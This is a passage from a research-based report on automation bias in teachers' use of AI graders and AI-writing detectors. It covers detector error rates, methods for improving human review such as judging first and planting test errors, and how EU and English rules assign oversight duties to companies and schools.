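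The groups overlap, and the estimates are imprecise enough that some of the differences between them may be due to chance. Teachers also rated their own grasp of technology, so the result reflects confidence more than knowledge. Still, schools shouldn't assume that a young teacher who is a keen user of AI will catch more errors in AI grades than an older colleague who dislikes it.

### One essay beside two detector reports

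Teachers can check an AI grade against the student's work, but they usually can't tell from reading a text whether an AI-writing detector is right about who wrote it. The detector's percentage also shouldn't affect their judgement of whether the argument is coherent.

It did in an experiment by Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*. They wrote a Chinese course paper about online education, intended to be of medium quality, and gave it to 214 university teachers with a report from "AcademicCheck", a detector they had invented. The report put the paper's "AI content" at either 7% or 87%. Some versions also showed four sentences in red, with wording that directed the teacher to them. These sentences were stock phrases with no obvious errors.

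| Average score out of 100 | Report showed 7% | Report showed 87% |
|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 73.3 | 60.6 |
| Four sentences in red | 71.9 | 51.6 |

Without highlighting, the higher percentage lowered the average score by nearly 13 points, or about two and a half times the standard deviation within each group. That is a very large effect for an experiment of this kind. Partial eta squared for the percentage was 0.745, meaning that the percentage accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in scores that remained after setting aside the effects of the highlighting.

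The red sentences made little difference with a 7% report but took off another nine points with an 87% one. A teacher who already suspects a pupil may see an ordinary phrase such as "in conclusion" as proof. Ratings of the paper's logical structure also fell, from 4.5 out of 7 with the mildest report to 2.9 with the most alarming, although every teacher read the same argument.

Automation bias may not explain the whole drop in scores. A teacher who believes that AI wrote most of a paper has reason to give the student less credit for originality, and the experiment can't separate that penalty from a lower opinion of the writing. The low rating for logical structure is harder to justify, because an argument doesn't become less coherent when a machine writes it. But teachers who were annoyed about suspected cheating may have marked everything down.

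The experiment probably also exaggerates what happens in practice. Du and colleagues chose two extreme percentages, used a single paper, and gave teachers no information about the student. Only 16 of the 214 teachers had ever used a detector or a similar tool. No group marked the paper without a report, so we don't know how much of the difference came from the 87% report lowering scores and how much from the 7% report reassuring teachers.

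Teachers who saw the higher percentage also said they would be more likely to ask the student to revise the paper or explain how they wrote it. Asking for an explanation is reasonable when a report is doubtful, but the lower score is more worrying because the student may never find out what caused it.

### How often detectors accuse the wrong pupil

Whether teachers' deference to detectors is a problem depends partly on how often detectors are wrong. Detectors look for statistical patterns, such as predictable word choices and little variation between sentences, that also appear in some people's writing.

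*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, very rarely gave a false "AI" label to essays that applicants wrote before ChatGPT existed. But Pangram made many more mistakes when the researchers also counted its "mixed" label, which means part human and part AI. A teacher who treats a "mixed" label as evidence of AI use is therefore using a much less reliable test.

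Detectors have more trouble with human writing that an AI has lightly edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI lightly edited human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that pupils hand in 1,000 essays and AI wrote 200 of them. A detector flags 160 of the 200 and eight (1%) of the other 800, so about 95% of its flags are correct. That share is high partly because AI-written essays are much more common than the crises that school monitoring software looks for. Now suppose that 300 of the 800 pupils who wrote their own essays had an AI tool tidy them up, and the detector flags 120 (40%) of those. It also flags five of the other 500, so AI wrote only 56% of the flagged essays.

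Whether the 120 pupils broke a rule depends on their school's policy. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) cites an analysis that found many of 24 academic integrity policies vague about which uses of AI are allowed.

Pupils who learned English later may face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged. The best-known evidence is a 2023 study in which detectors flagged more than 60% of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but fewer than 10% of essays by native speakers. That study was small and the detectors are now old. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) points to later evidence that carefully developed detectors need not have this bias.

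A much larger study, *Style as a Confound* (2026), compared versions of the same documents rather than different groups of writers. It ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents, before and after professional editing of the English. Editing lowered the AI scores from some detectors and raised them from others, and the change was large enough to matter in seven of the 13. So a pupil who gets help with their English can't know whether the help will make an accusation more or less likely.

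*AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, concludes that no single accuracy figure applies to all detectors. It mentions one study in which a detector cleared all 160 genuine student assignments. That is reassuring about one tool on one set of assignments, but a school would need a figure for its own detector and settings, based on work by pupils like its own.

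Even a low error rate adds up for a pupil whose teachers scan everything. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays written without AI, and its errors are independent, a pupil who writes 40 such essays has about a one in three chance of at least one false flag. The errors probably aren't independent, because a detector that misjudges a pupil's style may flag that pupil repeatedly. Most pupils would then never be falsely flagged, but a few would be flagged often enough to make them miserable.

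### What teachers do with the score

NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, which found that over 40% of US teachers of grades 6 to 12 used an AI-writing detector in the 2024–25 school year. Even a low score can be enough for a teacher to accuse a pupil. In one case from the article, a 17-year-old in Maryland wrote about the music she listens to, and a detector put the probability that she had used AI at 30.76%. She asked her teacher to try a different detector, but the teacher didn't reply and lowered her grade.

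Two months later the teacher met the girl's mother and said they had never seen the message. The teacher no longer believed the girl had used AI. The school district says it advises teachers not to rely on detectors, and the teacher had used this one on their own initiative. The girl now runs her homework through several detectors and rewrites any sentence they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment.

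GPTZero's chief executive says that a GPTZero score below 50% means the text is more likely to have been written by a human, so by that standard a score of 30.76% should have reassured the teacher. But percentages from different detectors mean different things, and a teacher who switches between tools could easily misread them. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many schools already use, reports how much of a text AI probably wrote, so a score of 30% means that AI probably wrote nearly a third of the essay. Turnitin also warns that its scores of 20% or less are less reliable, and that a score shouldn't be the only basis for acting against a student.

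John Grady, a high school teacher in Ohio, uses GPTZero more carefully. He runs every essay through it, and if the score is above 50%, he checks the document's revision history. If it shows few edits and little writing time, he asks the pupil about it. He estimates that about 75% of those who used AI admit it. The revision history is useful because it doesn't depend on the detector, though a pupil who drafts on paper would also leave a short one. Grady's method may miss pupils whose AI-written essays score below 50%.

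Universities have more experience with cases in which a detector's score is the only evidence. Washington State University scanned 148,547 pieces of work with Turnitin's detector in autumn 2024. Davis (2026) calculates in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* that a 1% error rate would have wrongly flagged about 1,485 of them. The true number would be somewhat lower, because the calculation treats every piece as human-written. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the university's hearings about AI use found the student "not responsible" because the accuser had no evidence besides the detector, though some of those students may have used AI.

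Davis also objects that instructors saw Turnitin's report and students did not, so a student couldn't explain a problem before the instructor became suspicious. If Du and colleagues are right about how such reports affect marking, a false flag could lower a student's mark without any accusation, leaving the student with nothing to appeal against.

Washington State dropped the detector in February 2026. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) lists others that have done so, including the University of Waterloo, which cited unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusations. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* reports that in January 2026 a New York court refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a student whom Adelphi University had found guilty of plagiarism after a Turnitin score of 100%.

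Many schools still pay for detectors. Broward County in Florida is spending more than $550,000 on a three-year contract with Turnitin. The district says that teachers, not the software, decide whether a pupil wrote something, and that the tool helps them start conversations. The policy is defensible if teachers follow it, but the Maryland district's advice to its teachers was also sensible and didn't protect the girl.

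### Recognising AI writing without a detector

Teachers who give up detectors can't simply rely on their own judgment. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues gave 273 trainee teachers in Germany feedback on a flawed learning goal for a mathematics lesson. Each trainee received one of 30 messages, written by education experts, fellow students or ChatGPT, and had to say which of the three had written it. They correctly identified 46% of the messages from students, 40% of those from experts and 36% of those from ChatGPT. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The trainees seem to have judged partly by length, since the messages they attributed to experts were longer than those they attributed to AI.

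These were short, polished messages, and a teacher who has read a pupil's work all year has much more evidence to judge by. Davis notes that people who use AI regularly recognise its writing better than those who don't, but that even they may wrongly accuse 4% or more of human writers.

Trainees rated ChatGPT's feedback as fairer and more useful when they thought a person had written it. But this belief had no detectable effect on how many of its suggestions they used when rewriting the learning goal. Only the quality of the feedback predicted how many they used. On average, trainees adopted 52% of ChatGPT's suggestions, 45% of the experts' and 42% of the students'.

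This seems to conflict with the Greek experiment, where the label changed what teachers did. But the researchers told the trainees to carry out the feedback's suggestions rather than their own ideas, so the trainees had little freedom to reject advice they distrusted. The researchers also didn't randomly assign the trainees' beliefs about who wrote the messages. A trainee may have concluded that a person wrote a message because they liked it, rather than liking it because they thought a person wrote it. Both studies indicate that people's opinions of an AI poorly predict how they will use its output.

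### AI grading in real classrooms

Teachers who have used AI grading with their own classes tend to say that checking its grades is worthwhile. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 19 teachers in Washington State who used Colleague AI's grader. This appears to be the same seven-week trial in which teachers rated AI summaries. Pupils in 33 classrooms handed in 936 pieces of work, and the AI graded 92% of the work in the typical classroom.

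Teachers liked the written comments better than the scores. One found that the AI had marked some pupils out of 20 on an assessment worth 10 points. Another complained that the AI deducted points for things that weren't in the rubric, the list of marking criteria. Of the 13 teachers who completed a survey, weighted so that each counted equally, 57% found the feedback clear and usable, while 18% found it incorrect or misleading.

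Many of the teachers described reviewing the AI's output as essential, even empowering. One compared the AI to a new teaching assistant and said, "I still review and make final grading decisions." Another asked a class whether the AI could grade all their work, and every pupil said no. "They want me to see their jokes and emotions," the teacher said. The same teacher thought the AI's feedback was better than their own.

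None of this shows how many wrong grades the teachers caught, because Tian and colleagues relied on volunteers' accounts and platform records and didn't re-mark the work to find remaining errors. The teachers also described conspicuous faults, such as a score out of 20 on a 10-point test. A 5 that should have been an 8 is harder to notice because it looks like an ordinary mark. The Greek teachers, who were also wary of AI grading, left much of this kind of error uncorrected.

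The study suggests that pupils can provide a check that the Greek experiment left out. Some asked their English teacher why the AI's comments were so positive when the score was low, and whether the grade was accurate. Pupils are likely to question harsh marks, which the Greek teachers were slower to correct when they came from an AI. This check helps pupils who feel able to challenge a teacher more than quiet pupils who assume that a low mark is deserved. Pupils are also unlikely to complain that a mark is too high.

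### Whether survey experiments predict real marking

The Greek experiment was in some ways easier than real marking. Teachers had one piece of work to look at, a list of the correct answers, and no other essays waiting. If they left part of an obvious error in place under those conditions, they might leave more of a subtle one when marking late at night. Essays also have no list of correct answers, so a teacher who doubts an AI's mark has less to check it against.

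In other ways it was harder to do well. The teachers didn't know the pupil, whereas the pupil's own teacher may remember that they have always been good at this topic. Nobody would suffer from a wrong mark or complain about it, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey, which typically took about seven minutes. Teachers in a school also learn how a particular grader behaves, though that could make them either more careful or more trusting. The sample was older and better educated than Greek teachers in general, which matters if age or education affects how readily teachers defer.

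Random assignment makes it hard to dispute that the AI label changed the marks in the experiment. But there is no good basis for applying the 22% to a real school, and even less for expecting a pupil to lose 13 points because of a detector report. Teachers in real schools probably do shift their judgements towards a wrong number, because this happened in both studies, with different tasks and in different countries.

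Two further trials should help. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a registered plan for about 1,500 teachers to mark several short pieces of work with no AI grade, with an AI grade, or with an AI grade and a brief explanation. Comparison with the group given no AI grade would show how much of the gap is anchoring and how much is ordinary disagreement between teachers. Some AI grades are correct and others wrong, so the trial can also measure under-reliance, which the first experiment could not because its suggested mark was always wrong.

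The second plan, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), is for 3,000 teachers to mark genuine handwritten work. A third work without AI, a third use an ordinary chatbot, and a third use an assistant that the researchers designed to be either fair or harsh. The researchers also vary the pupil's name to see whether AI reduces or increases any bias linked to it. Neither registration includes results. Both trials take place online, so their results will not show what teachers do when they will see the pupil in class the next morning.

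## What makes a reviewer more likely to catch errors

The Greek teachers who only partly corrected a wrong mark had all seen it before choosing their own. An obvious remedy is independent-first review, in which the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's output. Other remedies are meant to make errors easier to report, keep the reviewer alert, or tell the reviewer more about the tool. Some of them have had little or no effect in tests.

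### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested independent-first review with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read short classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer was correct only if both choices matched a key that seven experts had reviewed. In one scenario, a pupil rarely volunteers in whole-class questioning but takes notes and finishes the work. The misleading advice was to treat the pupil's silence as a lack of engagement and call on pupils at random.

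Yan randomly assigned 80 trainees to each of three groups. The first group answered, saw the AI's advice and answered again. The second saw the advice before answering, and the third had no AI. The advice was sound in six of the twelve scenarios and misleading in the other six, and the trainees didn't know which was which.

| Final answers that were correct | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
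|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Sound advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first had 1.91 times the odds of a correct answer compared with those who saw the advice first (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). Odds are the ratio of correct to wrong answers, so this does not mean they were right 1.91 times as often. They copied both the misleading plan and its reason 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those who saw the advice first. Judging first seems to have protected trainees from bad advice, since they did about as well as trainees without AI, while those who saw the misleading advice first did worse.

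When the AI's advice was correct, people who judged first had 0.82 times the adjusted odds of answering correctly (interval 0.60 to 1.13). The difference may be due to chance, but at the lower end of the interval, accuracy would fall from 66% to roughly 54%. People who have committed to an answer may be slow to give it up when the AI is right.

The value of the procedure therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the percentages in the table are accurate, judging first raised accuracy by 16 percentage points when the advice was bad and lowered it by one point when the advice was good. It would then improve overall accuracy if more than about 6% of the advice was bad. The true threshold could be well above or below that, because the loss on good advice is very uncertain.

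The study has other limits. Yan did not preregister the analysis, everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, and the same experts reviewed both the answer key and the advice. The trainees chose from a list and had no class waiting. Yan also excluded 12 trainees from the two AI groups for inattention or rushing, but including them changed the main result only slightly, to 1.81.

### Why the first judgement may not last

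Two earlier experiments are less encouraging. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Participants also saw a rating for each case, supposedly from an AI, and in the last case this rating contradicted the testimony. About half gave their own judgement before seeing the rating and the rest gave it afterwards.

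In the last case, 66.2% of those who had not yet seen the AI's rating judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. The first group then saw the AI's wrong rating and had to confirm or change it. Only 43.2% of them chose correctly at this step, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2%. In the second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, three of which had a wrong AI rating. Among those who judged before seeing the AI's rating, 31.3% were right on all three when they confirmed or changed it, compared with 29.5% of the others.

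Only 25 of the 150 people in the first experiment accepted the wrong rating outright. Most of those who answered incorrectly chose "medium", much as the Greek teachers settled on a score between 5 and 8.

The trainees in Yan's experiment may have held to their first judgement more firmly because they had no middle option and had committed to a reason as well as an answer. The final question may also have mattered, since Yan asked for the trainee's own answer, while Agudo and colleagues asked people to confirm or modify the AI's. Neither study tested these explanations, but a school can easily act on them by having teachers write one line of reasoning beside the first mark and by starting the final form from the teacher's mark instead of the AI's.

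Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should decide, the AI should give a second opinion, and a third party should examine any disagreement. In a school, a second teacher could re-mark the disputed work without seeing the first teacher's mark or the AI's.

The main drawback is that a teacher who marks every essay before opening the AI's grades saves very little time. The method also suits grades better than messages, because a tutor who has already written a reply doesn't need the AI's draft. It makes most sense for checking samples and for marks with serious consequences.

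### Making errors easy to report

The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected fewer AI errors when correcting took extra effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the full experiment, whose results are more mixed than that finding suggests.

The participants, online workers in the United States, checked greenhouse gas figures that a supposed AI had taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables and marked the AI's figure for each as correct or incorrect. Half of the participants also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's.

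The extra work of having to supply the figure made people less likely to reject the AI's figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who didn't have to, but this advantage disappeared after adjusting for age, sex and other characteristics.

Whether correction should be easy depends on whether false alarms or missed errors do more harm. When teachers read an AI tutor's conversations, a false alarm may waste two minutes of a colleague's time, while a missed error may go on misleading pupils. One click should therefore be enough to report a problem. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge whether the output is right and another correct it, but they did not test that arrangement.

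A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants had no meaningful effect. The bonus may have been too small, or participants may already have been trying their best.

### Planting errors on purpose

A reviewer's record shows only the errors the reviewer caught, as in Eedi's first trial. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend planting known errors, which they call "canaries", in the AI's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses one could then take a break, switch tasks or get more training.

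Suppose a department plants 20 errors in the conversations its teachers read, and the teachers catch 16, or 80%. They also find eight errors that the AI tutor made. If the tutor's errors were as hard to notice as the planted ones, it made about ten, and the teachers missed about two.

But the planted errors have to resemble real ones. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. A department that plants only typing mistakes will overestimate how well its teachers notice a bad explanation. It is better to copy several kinds of errors the tutor has made before.

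Planting errors may also help reviewers stay alert by making them less rare. It could raise the rate from about one in 720 drafts, as in Eedi's first trial, to one in 50. The image-search experiments described earlier suggest this could help, although people still missed many targets when only one in 100 images contained one. Applying these results to teachers is an inference.

Somebody has to write the planted errors and make sure that none reaches a pupil. Keeping them from pupils is easy when reviewers check copies of old conversations and harder when they check messages awaiting approval. Reviewers may also resent the test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the results in appraisals, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. For example, a teacher might become good at spotting planted conversations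 without becoming better at spotting errors.

### Limiting the workload

The same paper recommends enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and sharing long reviews among several people. These recommendations are consistent with the boredom that university tutors reported when they read conversations every week, but the experiments in this section do not establish how much one person can review well. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the ten tables in their study were probably too few to tire anyone.

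More time does not guarantee better checking either. A study by Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between how long people took and how accurate they were. In a fuller analysis, slower people missed fewer errors but also raised more false alarms. Beck and colleagues also cite research in which people anchored more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide.

Letting software check whatever doesn't need judgement may save a teacher's attention. For instance, a program could check a pupil's answer by substituting it into the equation, leaving the teacher to consider whether the AI tutor's explanation would make sense to a 13-year-old. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend such automated checks as a supplement to human review. They also suggest presenting related outputs together, which would make it easier to notice if the tutor had made the same mistake with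 six pupils.

### Explanations from the AI

The evidence is mixed on whether an AI's explanations help people check its work, as when a teacher reviews a mark from an AI grader. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. It also cites studies in which explanations helped, and others in which they made people rely on the AI more.

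An AI grader's explanation can help a teacher find a mistake if the teacher compares it with the pupil's work. But the explanation may itself be wrong, and it can make a wrong mark look carefully reasoned. An explanation that identifies something the teacher can check, such as the line of a proof where the pupil lost a mark, is more useful than a general comment that the argument lacks rigour. The last point is an inference from how people check things, and the meta-analysis doesn't settle it.

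### Telling people to be careful

Many products carry a warning, probably because adding one costs almost nothing. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments. People classified invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells, with advice that they were told came from an AI. The advice was good for most samples but always wrong for one kind. The table shows how often people misclassified that kind while receiving this advice.

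| Warning | Participants | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 175 students | 29% | 13% |
| A general statement that AI can be biased and make errors | 198 online participants | About 30% | 17% |
| The same general statement, in a repeat of the experiment | 243 online participants | 35% | 32% |

The first warning made a significant difference only in the second half of the trials with AI advice. Another group of students received the same information, phrased as 80% of the recommendations being correct. Their error rate was 20%, which was not significantly different from the rate in either of the other groups.

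The third experiment gives more reason for doubt. The warning had no significant effect while the AI was advising people. A group without AI made errors on only 4% of the same samples, so the task was easy, and the AI's advice led people into errors that the warning did little to prevent.

A more forceful instruction also failed. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people classify images, first alone and then with advice from a supposed AI whose accuracy fell partway through. They told everyone that the AI was good but fallible, and told some people to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The cautioned group accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% for the others, and gained slightly less from correct advice. Only one of the experiment's four versions showed the expected benefit.

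Similarly, the Estonian students who read an explanation of ChatGPT's faults then rejected more of its correct answers. A school risks little by telling staff the grader's error rate, especially if it's stated as the percentage wrong, but it shouldn't count the warning as a safeguard.

### Training staff and keeping their skills

To counter the loss of skill and vigilance described earlier, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend training people to know what kinds of error to expect and to notice when their attention is slipping. They also recommend that people keep doing the underlying task regularly without AI.

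This position paper collects ideas from earlier research and tests none of them. The two measures the authors call their own are also untested. The first tracks whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise, and the second tracks whether an AI's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. The authors argue that if a company trains its AI on reviewers' approvals, careless approvals could teach the AI to produce whatever is easiest to approve.

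Other research indirectly supports training reviewers in the subject itself. The low catch rate for errors that required understanding the rules suggests that a reviewer who doesn't know the material will miss the mistakes that matter most, however careful they are. A mathematics teacher covering a history class is therefore a poor choice to review the AI history tutor.

Choosing sceptical reviewers might help a little. Beck and colleagues found that people with less favourable views of AI caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct figures. In the Greek grading experiment, however, teachers who were wary of AI still deferred to its harsh marks. Peters and Scharlau's results also suggest that schools can't create scepticism by instruction.

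A second reason for reviewers to practise regularly without AI is that they may pick up its biases. In an experiment described in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, 100 people classified images with help from a biased AI and 99 classified them alone. After the AI was removed, the people it had helped still made more of its characteristic errors than the others did. A teacher who has used a harsh AI grader for a year may also have become harsher, in which case even the marks they give without seeing the AI's are not fully independent. The experiment used simple images and lasted minutes, so the effect may not be as strong in marking.

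### A procedure for one school

Suppose a mathematics department has six teachers and 600 pupils. Its AI tutor holds about 600 conversations a week, and its AI grader proposes marks out of 10 for 600 pieces of homework a fortnight. The assistant head, who chose neither tool, runs the checks on the reviewing. This follows Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's advice that an overseer should not benefit when the AI's output is approved.

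The school and its numbers are invented. In the table, "tested" means that researchers tried the main idea in an experiment, though not in a school like this one.

| Step | Who does it | How much | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree what counts as an error and how much help the tutor should give | All six teachers | One meeting a term | Inference |
| Read tutor conversations chosen at random | Each teacher, for their own classes | 10 a week, in half an hour | Inference, from sampling arithmetic |
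| Report a fault with one click | The teacher who finds it | Every fault | Tested, with more errors caught but more false alarms |
| Write up the fault and send it to the company | One teacher, by weekly rota | Every confirmed fault | Inference |
| Mark homework and note a reason before seeing the AI's mark | Each teacher | 10 random pieces a fortnight, and all work that counts towards a report | Judging first: tested, with mixed results. Noting a reason: inference |
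| Re-mark disputed work without seeing either mark | A second teacher | Whenever the two marks differ by 2 or more | Inference |
| Plant errors in copies of old conversations | Assistant head | Two per teacher a month | Inference |
| Mark a class set without the grader | Each teacher | Once every half-term | Inference |
| Switch off the tutor or grader | Head of mathematics or assistant head | The same day, without further approval | Inference |

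The department reads 60 conversations a week. If a fault occurs in 5% of all conversations, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it occurs in 1%, the chance is about 45% in one week and 91% over four. If teachers notice only 80% of the faults they read, their chance of catching the 5% fault in a given week is about 91%. Safety alerts don't depend on this sample and go straight to the staff member responsible for safeguarding.

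The random homework sample gives 60 independent marks a fortnight. If the differences between the AI's marks and the teachers' have a standard deviation of 1.5, the department can estimate the average difference to within about 0.4 marks, so it would probably notice if the AI was half a mark too harsh. It should also look at the largest differences individually, since an AI that is too harsh on unusual proofs and too generous elsewhere could have an average error of zero. Before the department starts using the AI, the teachers should mark 30 pieces and keep them. Re-marking a few each year, without looking at the old marks, would show whether the teachers' standards had changed.

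Each teacher spends half an hour a week reading conversations and another half-hour a fortnight checking the random homework sample, at three minutes a piece. The total is four and a half hours a week for the department, on top of the work that counts towards reports. If this is too much, the department should read fewer conversations, but read them properly, and accept that it will find faults later.

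Four figures show whether the checking works:

- **The share of planted errors that teachers catch.** There are 36 in a three-month term. If teachers catch 29, the rate is 81%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. Each teacher sees only six, too few to judge an individual, so the assistant head reports one figure for the department.
- **The average difference between the AI's marks and the teachers' first marks.**
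- **How far teachers move towards the AI's mark after seeing it.** If a second marker agrees with the teacher's first mark, the movement was a mistake.
- **Minutes spent per conversation.** If the time falls while teachers keep passing the same share of conversations, they may have stopped reading closely. They may also just have become quicker, which the planted errors can help to show.

The department should decide in advance when it will switch a tool off. It might switch the tool off after any dangerous reply, after the same wrong explanation appears in three conversations in a week, or when the grader's average error exceeds half a mark for two fortnights in a row. Both people who can make the decision need administrator rights, because a teacher's account may not be able to switch the tool off. Once it is off, pupils work from the textbook and teachers mark by hand until someone has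 tested a correction.

If teachers catch fewer than 70% of the planted errors over a term, the assistant head should find out which kinds they miss, then shorten the reading sessions or arrange training on those errors. Until the rate improves, a week with no reported faults is poor evidence that the tutor made none.

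## Who must oversee, and who answers when oversight fails

Most rules on children's AI tools require a company to make oversight possible, or a school to appoint an overseer, but don't require anyone to measure how well the oversight works. For example, no law requires the hypothetical mathematics department to plant errors and count how many its teachers catch. The European Union, England and the United States differ in how much they expect of the company, the school and the parent.

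### What the EU asks of the company and the school

The main oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act divides these duties between the provider (usually the company that makes the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it, such as a school).

The provider's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

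- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These abilities correspond to knowledge and power, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The article doesn't mention whether the overseer has the time and motivation to use these abilities.

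Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. The provider has to help overseers stay aware of the bias, which is a weak requirement because warnings achieved little in the experiments described earlier. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the division of duties doesn't match the causes of the bias. Even if the provider writes an excellent manual, the school controls the teacher's workload and may set 90 essays to approve by Monday.

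The Act requires a stronger check for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, but not for systems that grade students. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the school's duties. The school must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell pupils when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. If the school has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

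"Support" could mean enough time to read, but the Act doesn't specify a number of essays or minutes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias. Providers of AI systems for education generally assess their own compliance, without an outside examiner. National authorities can investigate and impose fines, though each country decides how far public bodies can be fined. An inspector could easily confirm that a stop button exists and that a teacher attended training, but would need a test like the planted errors to find out whether the teacher catches wrong marks.

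### Which tools the EU rules cover, and when

The Act's list of high-risk uses, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes four in education. They are deciding admission or assigning pupils to schools, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. Examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* show where the boundaries lie:

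| Tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| A grader that proposes marks counting towards a final evaluation | Yes |
| A learning assistant whose reports help a teacher decide end-of-term grades | Yes |
| Software that watches for cheating during an exam | Yes |
| A language app that a child chooses to use, with no certificate | No |
| A tool that adapts lessons for a dyslexic pupil without assessing them | No |
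| A plagiarism check on homework | No |
| Software that watches corridors for bullying | No, unless it identifies people remotely |

The Commission doesn't mention AI-writing detectors. It excludes plagiarism checkers because they analyse finished work and don't monitor a test, and the same reasoning would exclude a detector used on homework. A detector built into a grading tool is harder to exclude if it affects the mark.

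An AI tutor that only helps with algebra homework also seems to fall outside the category, even if it gives every pupil the same wrong explanation. So do companion chatbots, general chatbots and software that looks for signs of self-harm in pupils' messages. The category depends on a tool's intended purpose, so a school that officially adopts a general chatbot as its grader could bring the chatbot within the rules. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* notes that a deployer can become the provider, and the school might then have the company's duties as well as its own.

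Parents have no duties under the Act when they use AI at home, because the amended text still exempts individuals whose use is purely personal (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The main protection that reaches children at home is the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. A child who knows that a companion is software may still confide in it, and no one is required to tell an adult.

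The high-risk rules were also due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July as the date of the amending law's entry into force. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on Annex III systems, including those in education.

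Many schools will have longer to comply. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a system already on the market by the start date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A state-school pupil who is 12 today could therefore be 15 or 16 before the duties apply to a grading tool the school already uses. AI products change often, though, and a significant redesign could end the exemption sooner.

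### What England asks of suppliers

England's standards cover many of the tools that the EU's high-risk rules leave out. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out what the department expects of generative AI products for schools and colleges, including tutors and chatbots. The standards, updated in January 2026, are mainly for developers and suppliers, but schools can also use them when choosing a product.

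A product for pupils should block harmful content and alert staff when a pupil tries to reach it or when messages suggest a child is at risk. Before the product goes live, the supplier should have the school enter and confirm contact details for its designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. High-risk alerts should reach that person within an agreed time. The product should also have time limits that only a teacher or administrator can reset, and it should not show a full solution until the pupil has made a genuine attempt.

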